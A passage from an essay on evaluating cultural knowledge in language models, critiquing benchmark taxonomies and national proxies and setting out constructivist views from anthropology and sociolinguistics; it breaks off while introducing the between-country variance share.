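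The table also shows how much the categories overlap. Hershcovich and colleagues concede that their dimensions are hard to separate, and mention that levels of formality in Japanese reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society. They discuss beer reviews twice, once as irrelevant to people who don't drink and once as possibly offensive to them. Overlap is harmless in a library catalogue, where a book can have two subject headings, but harder to handle in a test, where someone has to decide whether a model that leaves out the grandparents has failed at style, values or knowledge.

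Another difficulty with the 2025 scheme is that its demographic element includes nationality, along with income and education, and many studies use nationality to decide whose culture they are measuring. Nationality can then both define a culture and be one of its elements. Liu and colleagues have a good reason to include it, since the people who write and label a dataset affect its contents, but it describes who supplied the data and is not obviously an element of their culture.

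### An audit of about twenty benchmarks

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied their scheme to 20 benchmarks, which they picked by hand to cover various formats and widely cited tests. Most treated culture as knowledge or preference. The team also identified six recurring faults and recorded in a table which benchmarks had each one. Adding up the marks gives:

| Fault | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|
| Relying on online platforms whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
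| Treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole group | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales or yes/no answers | 7 |
| Treating nation states as cultures | 6 |
| Assuming that the members of a culture agree | 6 |
| Removing the context of a question | 4 |

These totals are out of 21, the number of rows in the table. One row is for CoCo-LM, which the paper's appendix describes as a pretraining objective, a way of training a model rather than testing one. It may be there by mistake.

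The low count for nation states is more surprising. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, Michael goes to a dinner party and empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable. It was not, because the story is set in Egypt, and the country's profile says that guests should leave a little food. In one version of the test, the only context the model gets beyond the story is the country's name. Yet AlKhamissi and co-authors do not mark NormAd as equating nations with cultures, though they do mark BLEnD, which treats Assam and West Java separately from the countries they belong to.

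They may have given NormAd credit for its other versions, which supply a general value or the exact rule of etiquette along with the story. But NormAd relies on national categories even for its "neutral" stories, which are meant to neither follow nor break a local norm. Rao and colleagues based these stories on norms from countries in a different cluster of the Inglehart–Welzel map. In one neutral story for Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who arrives unexpectedly. Many Mexicans would presumably call that good manners. The neutral label depends on the assumption that a norm from one part of the map has no bearing on life in another.

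The paper's text and table are also inconsistent in places. The text lists LLM-GLOBE among the benchmarks that treat annotators as representatives, and BBQ and CASA among those that remove context, but the table leaves all three cells blank. The totals are therefore rough, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say they did not aim for a representative sample. The faults are easier to confirm than the totals. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

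The errors may even strengthen their main complaint, that few benchmarks test culture as something people do in a situation. They give four examples of benchmarks that treat culture as dynamics. One is CoCo-LM. Another, BLEnD, mostly asks short factual questions, such as the one about family holidays. A third, Moral Stories, is marked as lacking context, which a test of dynamics needs most. That leaves CuLEmo, which tests how people in different cultures understand emotions.

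### Why a list is not a theory

A team that corrected all six faults and wrote good questions for every element on the longest list would know much more about what models can do, but it still could not say how the elements affect one another. Liu and colleagues note that all the elements can interact and that their taxonomy leaves this out. They suggest that future research could examine, for example, how a change in values alters social norms over time. If young people in Chennai come to care more about independence, they might drop the grandparents' names from the invitation, or they might pay for the wedding themselves but, out of affection, keep the names, and the taxonomy is compatible with both outcomes.

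A list also doesn't show how much each element should count. If all elements counted equally, a model that can name every dish at a Tamil wedding but addresses the bride's grandfather rudely would get a decent average score. The right weights depend on what the model is used for. A caterer's ordering system needs the dishes, while a program that drafts letters needs the forms of address.

The most serious gap concerns boundaries. Zhou and colleagues complain that researchers study food, etiquette or values without a framework to unify them. Calling these facets of one culture assumes that the same people share all of them. Each facet divides a population into groups whose members resemble one another in that respect. A single label can stand for the whole culture only if the groups for food, language, values and other facets roughly coincide.

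Different facets of culture need not group people in the same way. A surgeon and a farm labourer in Peru might eat and speak like other Peruvians, and a surgeon and a farm labourer in Vietnam like other Vietnamese, while the two surgeons share one view of divorce and the two labourers share another. Sorting the four by food would group them by country, but sorting them by their views on divorce would group them by occupation. Researchers who averaged each country's survey answers would find no difference between the countries on divorce and might conclude that the subject has nothing to do with culture.

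Real populations are less tidy, though researchers have found that values cluster by occupation and wealth as well as by country. The groups in the taxonomists' own examples are bounded in different ways. Liu and her co-authors mention that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, a difference between regions, and that a household living on less than $50 a month owns different things from one living on $5,000, a difference in income. Hershcovich and colleagues describe the Nordic countries as a fairly homogeneous culture with several languages, and English as a language with many cultures.

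Someone who favours national categories could answer that country may still be the best single label if most of the facets follow it to some extent. That may be true, but it depends on how the facets vary together, which a list of facets cannot show.

### Language and country as separate cues

With a language model, an experimenter can easily check whether two proxies are interchangeable by changing one and holding the other fixed. The results describe models, not people, but developers who use proxies to adapt a model need that information.

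*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the language of a prompt from the country of the user. The audit put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including one about an arranged marriage and one about a career that the user's parents opposed. Some prompts were in English and others in a main language of the user's country. Some also included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

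The cleanest comparison keeps the sentence about the country and changes only the language. Switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.144 points and Gemini's more individualist by 0.139. GPT-5.4's advice also became more individualist, by 0.094 points, but that difference could be due to chance. If language and country were just two ways of indicating the same culture, it would be odd for the same change to shift two models in opposite directions.

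These shifts are small, however, and the two raters' scores correlated at only 0.575. With one test for each of three models, a standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Claude's result (p = 0.017) is right at that threshold, and Gemini's (p = 0.034) does not meet it. Small shifts also warrant caution more generally, because *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that noise exceeded the differences between models in 42% of the combinations of model and question it examined.

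Gemini's advice was more individualist in local languages than in English only when the prompt also named the country. When the prompt did not name a country, its advice in those languages was more collectivist than in English.

The effect of the country label looks more reliable. Adding it to an English prompt made all three models more collectivist, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. Changing the language without naming a country had a smaller effect, of 0.32 to 0.75 standard deviations. Both comparisons use the same baseline of English prompts that name no country, so the figures partly mix the effect of the cue with differences between countries. But they are consistent with the earlier finding by Anthropic's researchers that naming a country steered a model more than using that country's language did.

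The subject of the dilemma also mattered. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the World Values Survey results for the user's country. The gap was 1.85 points for a dilemma about a woman's career after marriage, but −0.26 for a dilemma about challenging a manager, where the models were slightly more deferential than the survey results. A single score for individualism would hide this difference between home and work.

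The exact gaps are less reliable than the comparison of languages, because the survey questions only loosely matched the dilemmas. For instance, Jeripity Venkata compared advice on arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce, but someone can approve of divorce and still want their parents to choose their first spouse.

Other studies suggest that one proxy cannot simply replace another. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgements changed with the language of the prompt but only partly matched the cultural patterns found in people. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to infer a pictured person's moral values from cues to nationality, religion or wealth. Removing the person's background from the prompt changed the match with survey data most for nationality and left it nearly the same for religion and wealth. Every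 model also got the relationship between social status and respect for authority backwards. A test's reliability may therefore depend on which proxy the researcher picks.

Some evidence favors unification. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) altered the internal activity of three models to push their answers along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The answers also moved along the other axis, in a way that mirrored correlations in the human survey data. So at least some facets are connected inside the models, and a developer who adjusts one may unintentionally change another. But both axes measure values and come from the same survey, so their connection is weak evidence on whether values are linked to food or forms of address.

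### Country, value and norm

In a larger experiment, *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gave models several kinds of cultural evidence, separately and together, using 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. The documented norm is not to open gifts straight away, so the correct answer is to put it aside.

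The prompt could name the country, state the norm, or state a general value, such as the importance of not offending others. It could also combine these or leave them all out. In a final version, it named the country and stated a false norm, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The team tested three open models in two ways. In one, the model chose between two options. In the other, it wrote free advice, and two other language models judged whether the advice fitted the documented norm. Each cell gives the percentage correct on the two-option test, followed by the percentage of free answers that fitted the norm:

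| Evidence in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| Norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| Country and norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
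| All three | 94.7 / 93.2 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 99.5 / 98.1 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

The rows with values cover only the 3,495 scenarios to which a value applied, so they are not directly comparable with the others. On those scenarios, the three models gave fitting advice 62.9%, 69.4% and 77.4% of the time when given only the country. Given only a value, Llama and Qwen did about as well and Gemma did worse. Giving both cues raised the country-only rates by 8.4 to 13 points. The two cues therefore give a model different information, as a taxonomist would expect. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model uses the country to identify the right culture and the value to identify which aspect of the situation to address.

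Stating the norm helped most, but this is partly a test of reading. A model told that Indonesians do not open gifts immediately can answer without knowing anything about Indonesia. More interestingly, naming the country still made a difference. Without it, the models often ignored norms that went against their usual answer. For countries outside the English-speaking world, they followed such norms 61–67% of the time without the country's name and 88–92% of the time with it.

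The false norms misled the models for a similar reason. The models usually followed them, even when they had answered correctly from the country alone. The team then blocked Llama and Gemma from using the words of the false norm while generating an answer. The share of fitting answers rose from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma, close to the level when no norm was stated. So the models still had the information about the country but gave more weight to the prompt.

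The study's design may account for some of these results. Arif and colleagues took every norm from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that describes customs country by country and is also the source of NormAd's rules of etiquette. A language model extracted the norms, wrote the scenarios and assigned values to each norm. The correct answer is whatever the country's profile implies, so the country's name was bound to help a model that knew anything about the place. The value was likely to help too, because it was chosen to fit the norm. The experiment never sets the values of a social class against the customs of a country. It also did not vary religion or region, so it could not have found that either predicts behaviour better. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the country as the unit of culture and do not capture variation within it.

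Other results do not follow from the labels. When the prompt gave no cultural evidence, the models did better on Anglophone countries by 21.8 to 26.3 points, though nothing in the design forced this. Naming the country cut the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The source of a claim also had a large effect when the answer key stayed the same. The models resisted the false norm at most 7.5% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, but 43.2% to 91% of the time when the user expressed doubt about it.

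The labels matter more when researchers try to fix the problem. Arif and colleagues trained the models to correct false norms, which raised resistance to between 85% and 93%, even for countries not in the training data. But a statement that is false about Indonesians in general may be true of one Indonesian family. If a user explains that her relatives always open presents at once, a model trained this way might correct her. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. The model cannot learn from the data when a correction is appropriate, because they contain only one right answer per country for each situation.

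### The taxonomists' reply

Taxonomists could accept nearly all of this. They don't claim that a list explains culture, and a field can use a classification before it has a theory. Linnaeus sorted plants and animals a century before Darwin explained why the groups existed. Liu and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a "useful checklist" for people who build systems. Their table of recent datasets lists 19 papers on norms and morals and only three on communicative goals. Without a shared vocabulary, those 19 teams could all have said they were studying culture, and the lack of work on apologies, requests and refusals would have been harder to notice.

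This is a good defence of taxonomies as a way to organise research. The comparison with Linnaeus gives less support to the categories themselves, because the three schemes put the same features of a wedding invitation in different places. The gaps a researcher sees therefore depend on the scheme they use. The 21 semantic domains show that hardly anyone has studied kinship terms, while the 2025 taxonomy shows a shortage of work on communicative goals. Neither includes aboutness, a category that Adilazuarda and colleagues took from the 2022 scheme. They found no work on it and were unsure how anyone would build a dataset for it.

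Researchers who find the gaps must also decide which to fill. The eleven elements in the 2025 taxonomy and the 75 countries in NormAd make 825 combinations, even without dividing countries by region, religion or class. No team will cover them all, and many may not matter to any user. Adilazuarda and colleagues think researchers could learn which combinations matter by studying real applications in particular places. They knew of no study that had done this.

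## The case for culture as constructed in interaction

In the constructed account, people create and change the groups and customs that researchers later record as a culture as they interact with one another. Country scores and taxonomies instead treat culture as something people have before they speak. On that view, a Dane grows up with Danish values, and her survey answers reveal them. If the constructed account is right, more detailed scores or longer taxonomies would not be enough, because both leave out the process that produces what they record.

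### What "constructed" means

Something constructed can still be real, although in everyday speech the word "constructed" often suggests that it is made up. People invented the seven-day week, and nothing in nature requires it, but billions of people share it and it is very hard to change. If a baker privately decides that Tuesday is Sunday, her suppliers, her customers and her children's school will still treat it as Tuesday. Revolutionary France introduced a ten-day week in 1793 and gave it up within little more than a decade.

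Culture and identity can be constructed without being freely chosen. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Language and Identity*, the linguist Kira Hall calls identity "the product rather than the source of linguistic practice", but she also describes people as improvising within social constraints. A job applicant can try to change his accent for an interview, but he may not be able to produce the new accent if he had little schooling, and he can't decide whether the panel will hear it as educated or fake.

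A constructivist can therefore accept that Danish culture exists and that it limits what Danes can do, but disagrees with Hofstede about where it comes from and what keeps it going. Hofstede attributes it mainly to values that people absorb by about the age of ten, while a constructivist attributes it to what people go on doing with each other, including arguing about what is properly Danish.

### Anthropologists turn against bounded cultures

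Geertz took a large step toward this view. In his example, a wink depends on a shared code, so he treated meaning as public rather than as a program inside one person's head. AlKhamissi and colleagues quote his description of culture as "webs of significance" that people weave themselves.

The longest example in Geertz's essay on thick description is a story he heard in Morocco in 1968 about events in 1912. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen. A local trade pact entitled him to compensation, so he set out with Berber allies, seized the flocks of the robbers' tribe and, after some bargaining, came home with 500 sheep. The French officers who had just occupied the area took him for a spy, jailed him and kept the sheep. Geertz found Jewish, Berber and French frames of interpretation in the story. The sheep were fair damages in one frame and evidence of treason in another, and Cohen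 could not have learned from a list of Moroccan customs which frame would prevail at the fort.

The next generation of anthropologists examined their own role. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this "writing culture" turn, named after a 1986 collection edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, as the view that researchers construct a culture by writing about it. Lila Abu-Lughod, a Palestinian-American anthropologist, opens her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture" by noting that the collection left out feminists and "halfies", people whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, foreign education or parentage. A halfie anthropologist can't easily separate her own society from the one she studies.

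Abu-Lughod calls culture "the essential tool for making other" (quoted in Sheedy, 2023, *Lila Abu-Lughod*). She argues that anthropologists' writing, which sets out to explain the differences between peoples, also helps produce those differences and makes the separation look self-evident. A benchmark can have a similar effect. The "neutral" Mexican story in NormAd implies a difference between Mexico and the norm's country of origin that no Mexican had reported.

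Abu-Lughod proposed that anthropologists write "ethnographies of the particular". They could ask how one Bedouin man and his three wives, whom she had known for a decade, lived with polygyny, instead of stating that a people practises it. General statements hide the arguments, regrets and changes of mind in such a household and make its members look like copies of a type. In a later article on the war in Afghanistan, *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, she warned against plastering "neat cultural icons like the Muslim woman" over messy history and politics.

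Describing a particular household can help correct a general statement, but it can't replace one. Someone who wants to know whether polygyny is common or legal in a place needs the general fact, even if it reveals little about any one marriage. Abu-Lughod evidently finds some generalisations useful too, since her own argument starts with a claim about what most American anthropologists believe.

### Peoples and their places

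Abu-Lughod wrote about the line between self and other. Gupta and Ferguson (1992), in *Beyond "Culture"*, asked why that line so often coincides with a national border. They argued that social scientists had assumed, without examining it, that each people has one culture and one place. The same assumption is common outside social science. A school atlas gives each country its own colour, children learn that France is where the French live, and tourists go to India to understand "Indian culture".

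Some people don't fit national categories. Gupta and Ferguson ask what "the culture" is of farm workers who spend half the year in Mexico and half in the United States. They also quote a young white reggae fan from Balsall Heath, a mixed neighbourhood of Birmingham. He was half Scottish and half Irish and had grown up with black and Pakistani neighbours. He thought that England no longer existed, but he did not feel homeless. "We were born here, man," he said of Balsall Heath. Gupta, who had lived half his life in India and half in the United States, told the Stanford University News Service in 1993 that people struggle to make sense of such experiences because "our notions of culture are rooted in locations".

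Defenders of national averages could treat these people as exceptions, but Gupta and Ferguson also raise a more serious objection, that contact between groups can produce the differences that researchers then attribute to separate cultures. Their main example is the !Kung of the Kalahari desert. In *Nisa* (1981), Marjorie Shostak told the life story of a !Kung woman and presented her people as one of the last traditional hunter-gatherer societies, with little outside contact before the 1920s. In a 1989 history, Edwin Wilmsen found that San-speaking peoples such as the !Kung had dealt with their neighbours, and had often kept cattle, for as far back as the evidence goes. He argued that they looked like isolated foragers because a wider economy had made them its underclass. If he is right, researchers surveying !Kung culture would have measured a real difference but misunderstood its cause.

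Wilmsen's history is disputed too. Jacqueline Solway and Richard Lee replied in 1990 that some San groups had remained fairly independent until recent times, and the quarrel became known as the Kalahari debate. Gupta and Ferguson present Wilmsen's version as established, which was premature. But their method depends only on the weaker claim that researchers should find out whether a group was ever separate before treating it as a separate unit.

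Gupta and Ferguson describe space as "imagined (but not imaginary!)", and they point out that governments and national elites work hard to attach a people to a territory. Their view is surprisingly close to that of Minkov and colleagues, who treat African nations as sound units of comparison because states made them so. But Gupta and Ferguson want researchers to study how these units came about and who lost by it. They see immigration law, for instance, as one of the main means of keeping powerless people powerless.

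In 1997, Gupta and Ferguson extended the criticism to Geertz. They argued that reading a culture as a text still requires describing it as an integrated whole with its own meanings, separate from all other cultures. This criticism only partly applies to the story of Cohen's sheep, because three codes meet in it, though each code still belongs to a people.

### Three waves of sociolinguistics

Sociolinguists, who study how speech varies between people and situations, had a similar but more quantitative argument. *Three Waves of Variation Study* (Eckert, 2012) sorts their work into three waves.

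The first stage began with William Labov's 1966 study of New York City. Labov recorded people in casual interviews, in formal ones and reading aloud, and counted how often they pronounced the "th" in words such as "thing" as a "t". This pronunciation became rarer with each step up the class hierarchy, and also when any one person spoke more carefully. Researchers found similar regular class patterns in British cities, Panama and Iran. They chose speakers to fill categories such as class, sex and age, so people became, in Eckert's words, "bundles of demographic characteristics". Zhou and colleagues compare this stage to how cultural NLP now uses nationality.

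The class patterns had exceptions. The upper working class and lower middle class led the changes in local accents, and adolescents were ahead of younger children. If people simply lost local pronunciations as they moved up towards standard English, the poorest speakers should have led these changes. The exceptions suggested that local speech had some attraction of its own.

In the second wave, researchers spent long periods inside communities to find out what the attraction was. Eckert studied high schools around Detroit, where students divided themselves into "jocks", who built their lives around school activities and were heading for college, and "burnouts", who rejected the school as a place to belong and looked to the neighbourhood and the city. Jocks came mostly from the upper half of the local class hierarchy and burnouts from the lower half, but enough students crossed over for her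 to separate the effects of parents' class and students' own group. Students' use of the sound changes spreading out from Detroit varied with their group, not with their parents' class.

About half the students were neither jocks nor burnouts and called themselves "in-betweens". When Eckert included them in the statistics, cruising around Detroit predicted urban pronunciation better than group membership did. She concluded that the vowels signaled characteristics such as toughness and street smarts, and signaled a group only through those characteristics.

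Third-wave researchers start from that idea and treat identity as a performance that people put together from accents, clothes and other signs. Qing Zhang studied young managers in Beijing's foreign-owned financial firms who had adopted full tone, a feature of pronunciation from the Mandarin of Hong Kong and Taiwan. They also seldom used the "r" sound that Beijingers add to the ends of words, which many people associate with a smooth-talking local wheeler-dealer. Managers in state-owned firms never used full tone and kept the "r", and the contrast with the first group's cosmopolitan speech made them sound local.

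Such styles can develop quickly. Emma Moore followed a group of rebellious girls at a school in Bolton, England, for a year. During that time, several broke away to live more wildly as "townies". Their use of forms such as "I were drunk" rose from 25% to 48%, while use among the girls who stayed in the original group remained about the same.

Eckert's claim that this work has reversed the whole view of how language relates to society is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The class patterns of the first wave did not disappear, and a researcher who knew only a New Yorker's occupation could still have guessed something about how she pronounced her consonants. The later studies explain how such patterns arise and why the guess fails for so many individuals. They also show that constructivists can use quantitative methods. But nearly all of their measurements concern speech, and a Bolton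 townie may have changed her grammar in a year without changing her views on religion. Hofstede would put accents among the outer layers of his onion model, which he expects to vary more than values.

### Five principles, and what each would ask of a dataset

Bucholtz and Hall (2005), in *Identity and interaction*, condensed the third wave and related work in anthropology into five principles: emergence, positionality, indexicality, relationality and partialness. Zhou and colleagues offer these as the theory that cultural NLP lacks. The principles are about identity, which Bucholtz and Hall define as the "social positioning of self and other". Zhou and colleagues extend them to culture in general, but the principles fit some parts of culture better than others. For example, how to ferment soybeans is cultural knowledge, but a cook who does it alone isn't obviously positioning herself in relation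 to anyone.

Emergence means that identity arises in interaction rather than beforehand. This conflicts with the idea that people bring a finished national program to every conversation. Hall and Bucholtz (2013), in *Facing identity*, discuss an interview with a Vietnamese immigrant to the United States about a local campaign to make English the only official language. The woman hesitated, laughed and repeated herself until the interviewer made clear that she herself did not support such laws. After that, the woman spoke much more directly. A dataset that kept only her stated opinion would omit the reason for the change. To capture emergence, researchers would need whole conversations, including the questioner's part, and preferably several with the same person. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that researchers look for cultural categories in such data instead of fixing them in advance.

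The principle of positionality is that identity has several levels at once: broad categories such as nationality, local ones such as "burnout", and roles that may last only a few minutes. Any of these levels, including nationality, can be the one that matters at a given moment, which conflicts with the picture of subcultures in orbit around a national centre. In another interview that Hall and Bucholtz discuss, a foreign-born linguist asks a woman from Shetland about the Scots language. The linguist is the expert while they discuss the national language, but the Shetland woman becomes the expert when they turn to the Shetland dialect. A country label would stay the same throughout, so it would not explain the switch. A dataset would need labels that can change during a conversation and that include the speakers' own categories.

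Indexicality is the process by which a word, accent or practice comes to point to a social identity or stance. Zhou and colleagues regard it as the mechanism by which people construct culture. It calls into question the assumption in cross-national surveys that an answer means roughly the same thing everywhere. Elaine Chun found that Asian American high-school students used a "foreign speaker" style both to accommodate people with limited English, such as immigrant parents, and to mock them among friends. In an experiment by Kathryn Campbell-Kibler, listeners heard the full "-ing" in "walking" as pretentious when they thought the speaker was a southerner, and heard "walkin'" as an attempt to be folksy when they thought the speaker was a northerner. A model could not determine which meaning applied from the words alone. It would also need a record of who was speaking, to whom, in what setting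 and how the listener reacted. Zhou and colleagues mention a partial precedent, a dataset of conversations between players of a game that also records the game's state.

According to the principle of relationality, an identity gets its meaning from its relation to other identities. National scores are also comparative, but the researcher chooses the comparison, whereas the students in Eckert's schools chose their own, and not always as an outsider would expect. One group of especially wild burnout girls called the other burnouts jocks. Identities can also be related in ways other than similarity and difference. People dispute whether someone is genuine or fake, and whether an institution has the authority to say so. A dataset would have to record whom people compare themselves with, which a separate questionnaire for each country cannot do.

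Partialness means that any account of an identity is incomplete. What a person does is partly deliberate, partly habitual, and partly shaped by the situation and by how others see it. The account also reflects the position of whoever gives it. This conflicts with using a single answer key, so dataset builders would have to keep disagreements between annotators and describe their own part in choosing the questions. Zhou and colleagues admit that the lack of a single ground truth will trouble people who want to build dependable systems, and that concern is probably justified. If every account is partial, that criticism applies to any dataset, however good, and does not help anyone choose between two of them. Some answers are also wrong under any account, such as naming Chuseok as the main family holiday in Ethiopia.

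### Lupe and Patricia

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this process with an exchange between two Latina high-school students from Norma Mendoza-Denton's 2008 study of girls in gangs. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at. Patricia replies, mostly in English, that Lupe should not even talk to her in Spanish, "'cause your Spanish ain't all that".

The words alone are a question and an insult. But Mendoza-Denton knew that the two belonged to rival gangs, and she could see their stance and make-up. Eckert cites earlier work by Mendoza-Denton showing that the length of a gang girl's eyeliner indicated how willing she was to fight. With this background, Mendoza-Denton interprets Lupe's choice of Spanish as a claim to be authentically Mexican, which Patricia recognizes and rejects.

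Patricia says that Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough, not that Spanish has nothing to do with being Mexican. So although the girls disagree about Lupe, both treat Spanish as a sign of Mexican identity, and Zhou and colleagues argue that the quarrel reinforces that link.

A country label would be of little use here. The girls are contesting the label "Mexican", so a researcher who assigned it in advance would decide the argument in favor of one of them. If a survey asked whether Spanish matters to Mexican identity, both girls might say yes. Their answers would correctly identify a standard they share, but would miss how they use it against each other, which the transcript shows.

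The interpretation also relies heavily on Mendoza-Denton's long acquaintance with the girls as an ethnographer. Someone with only the transcript might think that Patricia wanted to be rude and used the first insult that came to mind. Two lines of talk aren't enough to rule that out, but Mendoza-Denton's knowledge of the girls makes the other reading more plausible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for similar disputes in online comment threads, where votes and the labels users attach to their names supply some of the context. Researchers would have many more disputes to study this way, but would know much less about the people involved.

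### The same dispute in computing

Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use and design computer systems, faced this problem before cultural NLP took its present form. In 2000, Aaron Marcus and Emilie Gould used Hofstede's dimensions to compare websites. They linked a Malaysian university's emphasis on its official seal and leaders to Malaysia's high score for power distance, and a Dutch university's emphasis on students to the Netherlands' low score. A designer could turn this into a rule that websites for countries with high scores should give official seals more space.

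Lilly Irani, Janet Vertesi and colleagues criticised this approach in "Postcolonial Computing" (2010). They called it taxonomic, because it sorts people into cultures and then attributes traits to them. They preferred a generative view, in which culture is a way people make the world meaningful together. A person takes part in several cultures at once, such as those of a nation, a profession and a family, and technology becomes part of what people use to make meaning. On this view, the interesting questions about the Malaysian website are what students make of the seal and whether the site changes how they deal with the university.

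The generative view also applies to designers. Irani and colleagues divide design into engagement with users, articulation of what the designers learn, and translation of this into a product, and they see the designers' assumptions in each step. For example, a team that goes to Kuala Lumpur to collect "cultural requirements" already assumes that Malaysians have culture while the team has only technology.

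The two views lead designers of language models to ask different questions. If the user in Osaka wants to refuse her boss's invitation, a taxonomic designer asks how deferential the refusal should be in Japan. A generative designer also asks what happens once the boss receives it. If thousands of employees send refusals in the same chatbot's wording, that wording might become the normal polite formula or a sign that the sender didn't care enough to write the message themselves, and neither result would be in the designer's original data.

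The effect of words also depends on who says them. Zhou and colleagues describe a podcast script, written by Google's program NotebookLM, in which one host mentions old films "your grandma might watch". A human presenter who said this would build rapport by drawing on ordinary experience. The program has no grandmother, and listeners who know this have to work out why the remark is there. A benchmark of culturally suitable phrases could still mark the line as correct.

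The generative view is harder to apply than a table of scores. In *Seeing Culture Everywhere*, Joana Breidenbach and Pál Nyíri recall a 2001 article in which they criticised the intercultural training industry for its reductive views of cultural difference. A university rector who read it told them he was convinced, then asked, "But then what do you propose?" He said government officials keep hearing that culture matters but have nowhere to find out how. Zhou and colleagues offer part of an answer with localization, which means adapting a system to a named audience and use. But the rector had a point, and a team with a release date may prefer crude scores to an approach that gives it good questions to investigate.

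### Brumann's defence of the concept

In "Writing for Culture" (1999), Christoph Brumann replied to anthropologists such as Abu-Lughod, who had objected that the word "culture" makes groups appear bounded, uniform, coherent and unchanging. Brumann agreed that anthropologists had often written as if groups were like this, but he thought they had used the concept carelessly and that it did not require these assumptions. He defined a culture roughly as the set of learned routines, and their products, that are characteristic of a group. Routines can be characteristic of a group even if some members don't follow them and some outsiders do.

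Suppose 70% of the people in one valley follow each of nine customs, from how they greet visitors to how they bury the dead, while 30% follow each of them in the next valley. Suppose too that, within each valley, following one custom makes nobody more or less likely to follow another. Only about 4% of the people in the first valley follow all nine (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04), so few people there are typical in every respect. But a visitor who assigns people to the first valley if they follow at least five of the customs, and otherwise to the second, will be right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% when using only one custom.

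The valleys therefore have different cultures in Brumann's sense, although the boundary between them is not sharp and nearly everyone is an exception in some way. This is a strong argument against the view that internal diversity alone disproves the existence of cultures. It is weaker against Gupta and Ferguson, who could accept all the figures and still ask how the valleys came to differ, perhaps because people in one owned the land that people in the other worked. The visitor also chose the nine customs. Other customs might have divided the same people by trade or religion, splitting both valleys.

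Brumann also argued on practical grounds that the public had taken up the word "culture", including the plural, and that if anthropologists dropped it they would leave the subject to people who used it far more crudely. Cultural NLP has a similar problem. Anyone who complains that language models serve Ethiopians badly assumes that one can talk about Ethiopians as a group with something in common that the models miss. A critic who rejected all such groups would have to give up the complaint or restate it person by person.

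### Why patterns persist

Constructivists also have difficulty explaining why culture is regular. If people created culture afresh in every interaction, nobody could learn it or predict anything from it. Children could never learn how to behave at a wedding if people made up new customs for each one. Similarly, a language model can learn Indonesian manners only because Indonesians repeat them, and a test written last year is useful this year only if most of its answers still hold.

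Constructivists reply that people mostly reuse what earlier interactions have left them. Bucholtz and Hall (2004), in *Language and Identity*, write that speakers "produce and reproduce" identities, and "reproduce" describes this reuse. Eckert describes how repeated use turns a new sign into a convention, which people can then use to make further distinctions. Hall and Bucholtz use the image of sediment for this build-up. In some societies, so many people have associated tact with women so often that a tactful remark can itself sound feminine. The linguist Elinor Ochs found the opposite association in Madagascar, because Malagasy men were the recognised masters of an admired, indirect style of public speaking. Both associations are stable enough for a model to learn, but neither is universal.

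Eckert's high schools also show how a pattern can outlast the people in it. Every public school in the Detroit suburbs had jocks and burnouts, although students stay for only a few years. Presumably each new class found the division in place, along with the clubs, teachers and parking lots that supported it, and adopted it, so students didn't need to have learned it in early childhood.

This reply meets the objection, but "patterns persist because people keep reproducing them" is nearly circular unless constructivists can also say when people will stop. The better studies do this. Beijing's new accent appeared when foreign finance created jobs in which sounding local was a disadvantage, and the Bolton girls' grammar changed when they made different friends. These cases suggest that constructivists, unlike Hofstede, should predict that a person's culture will change if the people she deals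 with change, even after childhood.

The prediction has held up fairly well for pronunciation and grammar. Eckert cites evidence that some people's accents keep changing throughout their lives, becoming more conservative in some cases and more innovative in others. Testing the prediction for values would require surveys that follow the same adults as they move between countries, jobs or social circles, which the sociolinguists did not collect. Such a test would have more difficulty distinguishing the constructed account from Smith and Bond's version of the national-culture account. They attribute national differences to schools, laws and workplaces, and school and work are also where people reproduce much of their culture.

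## How much of cultural difference nationality captures

Constructivists and defenders of national averages disagree about what makes compatriots alike, but both can measure how alike they are. The usual measure is the between-country share, the proportion of the total variance in some answer or score that lies between countries rather than within them. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If B is the variance of the countries' true averages and W is the variance among people in the same country, then

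share = B / (B + W)

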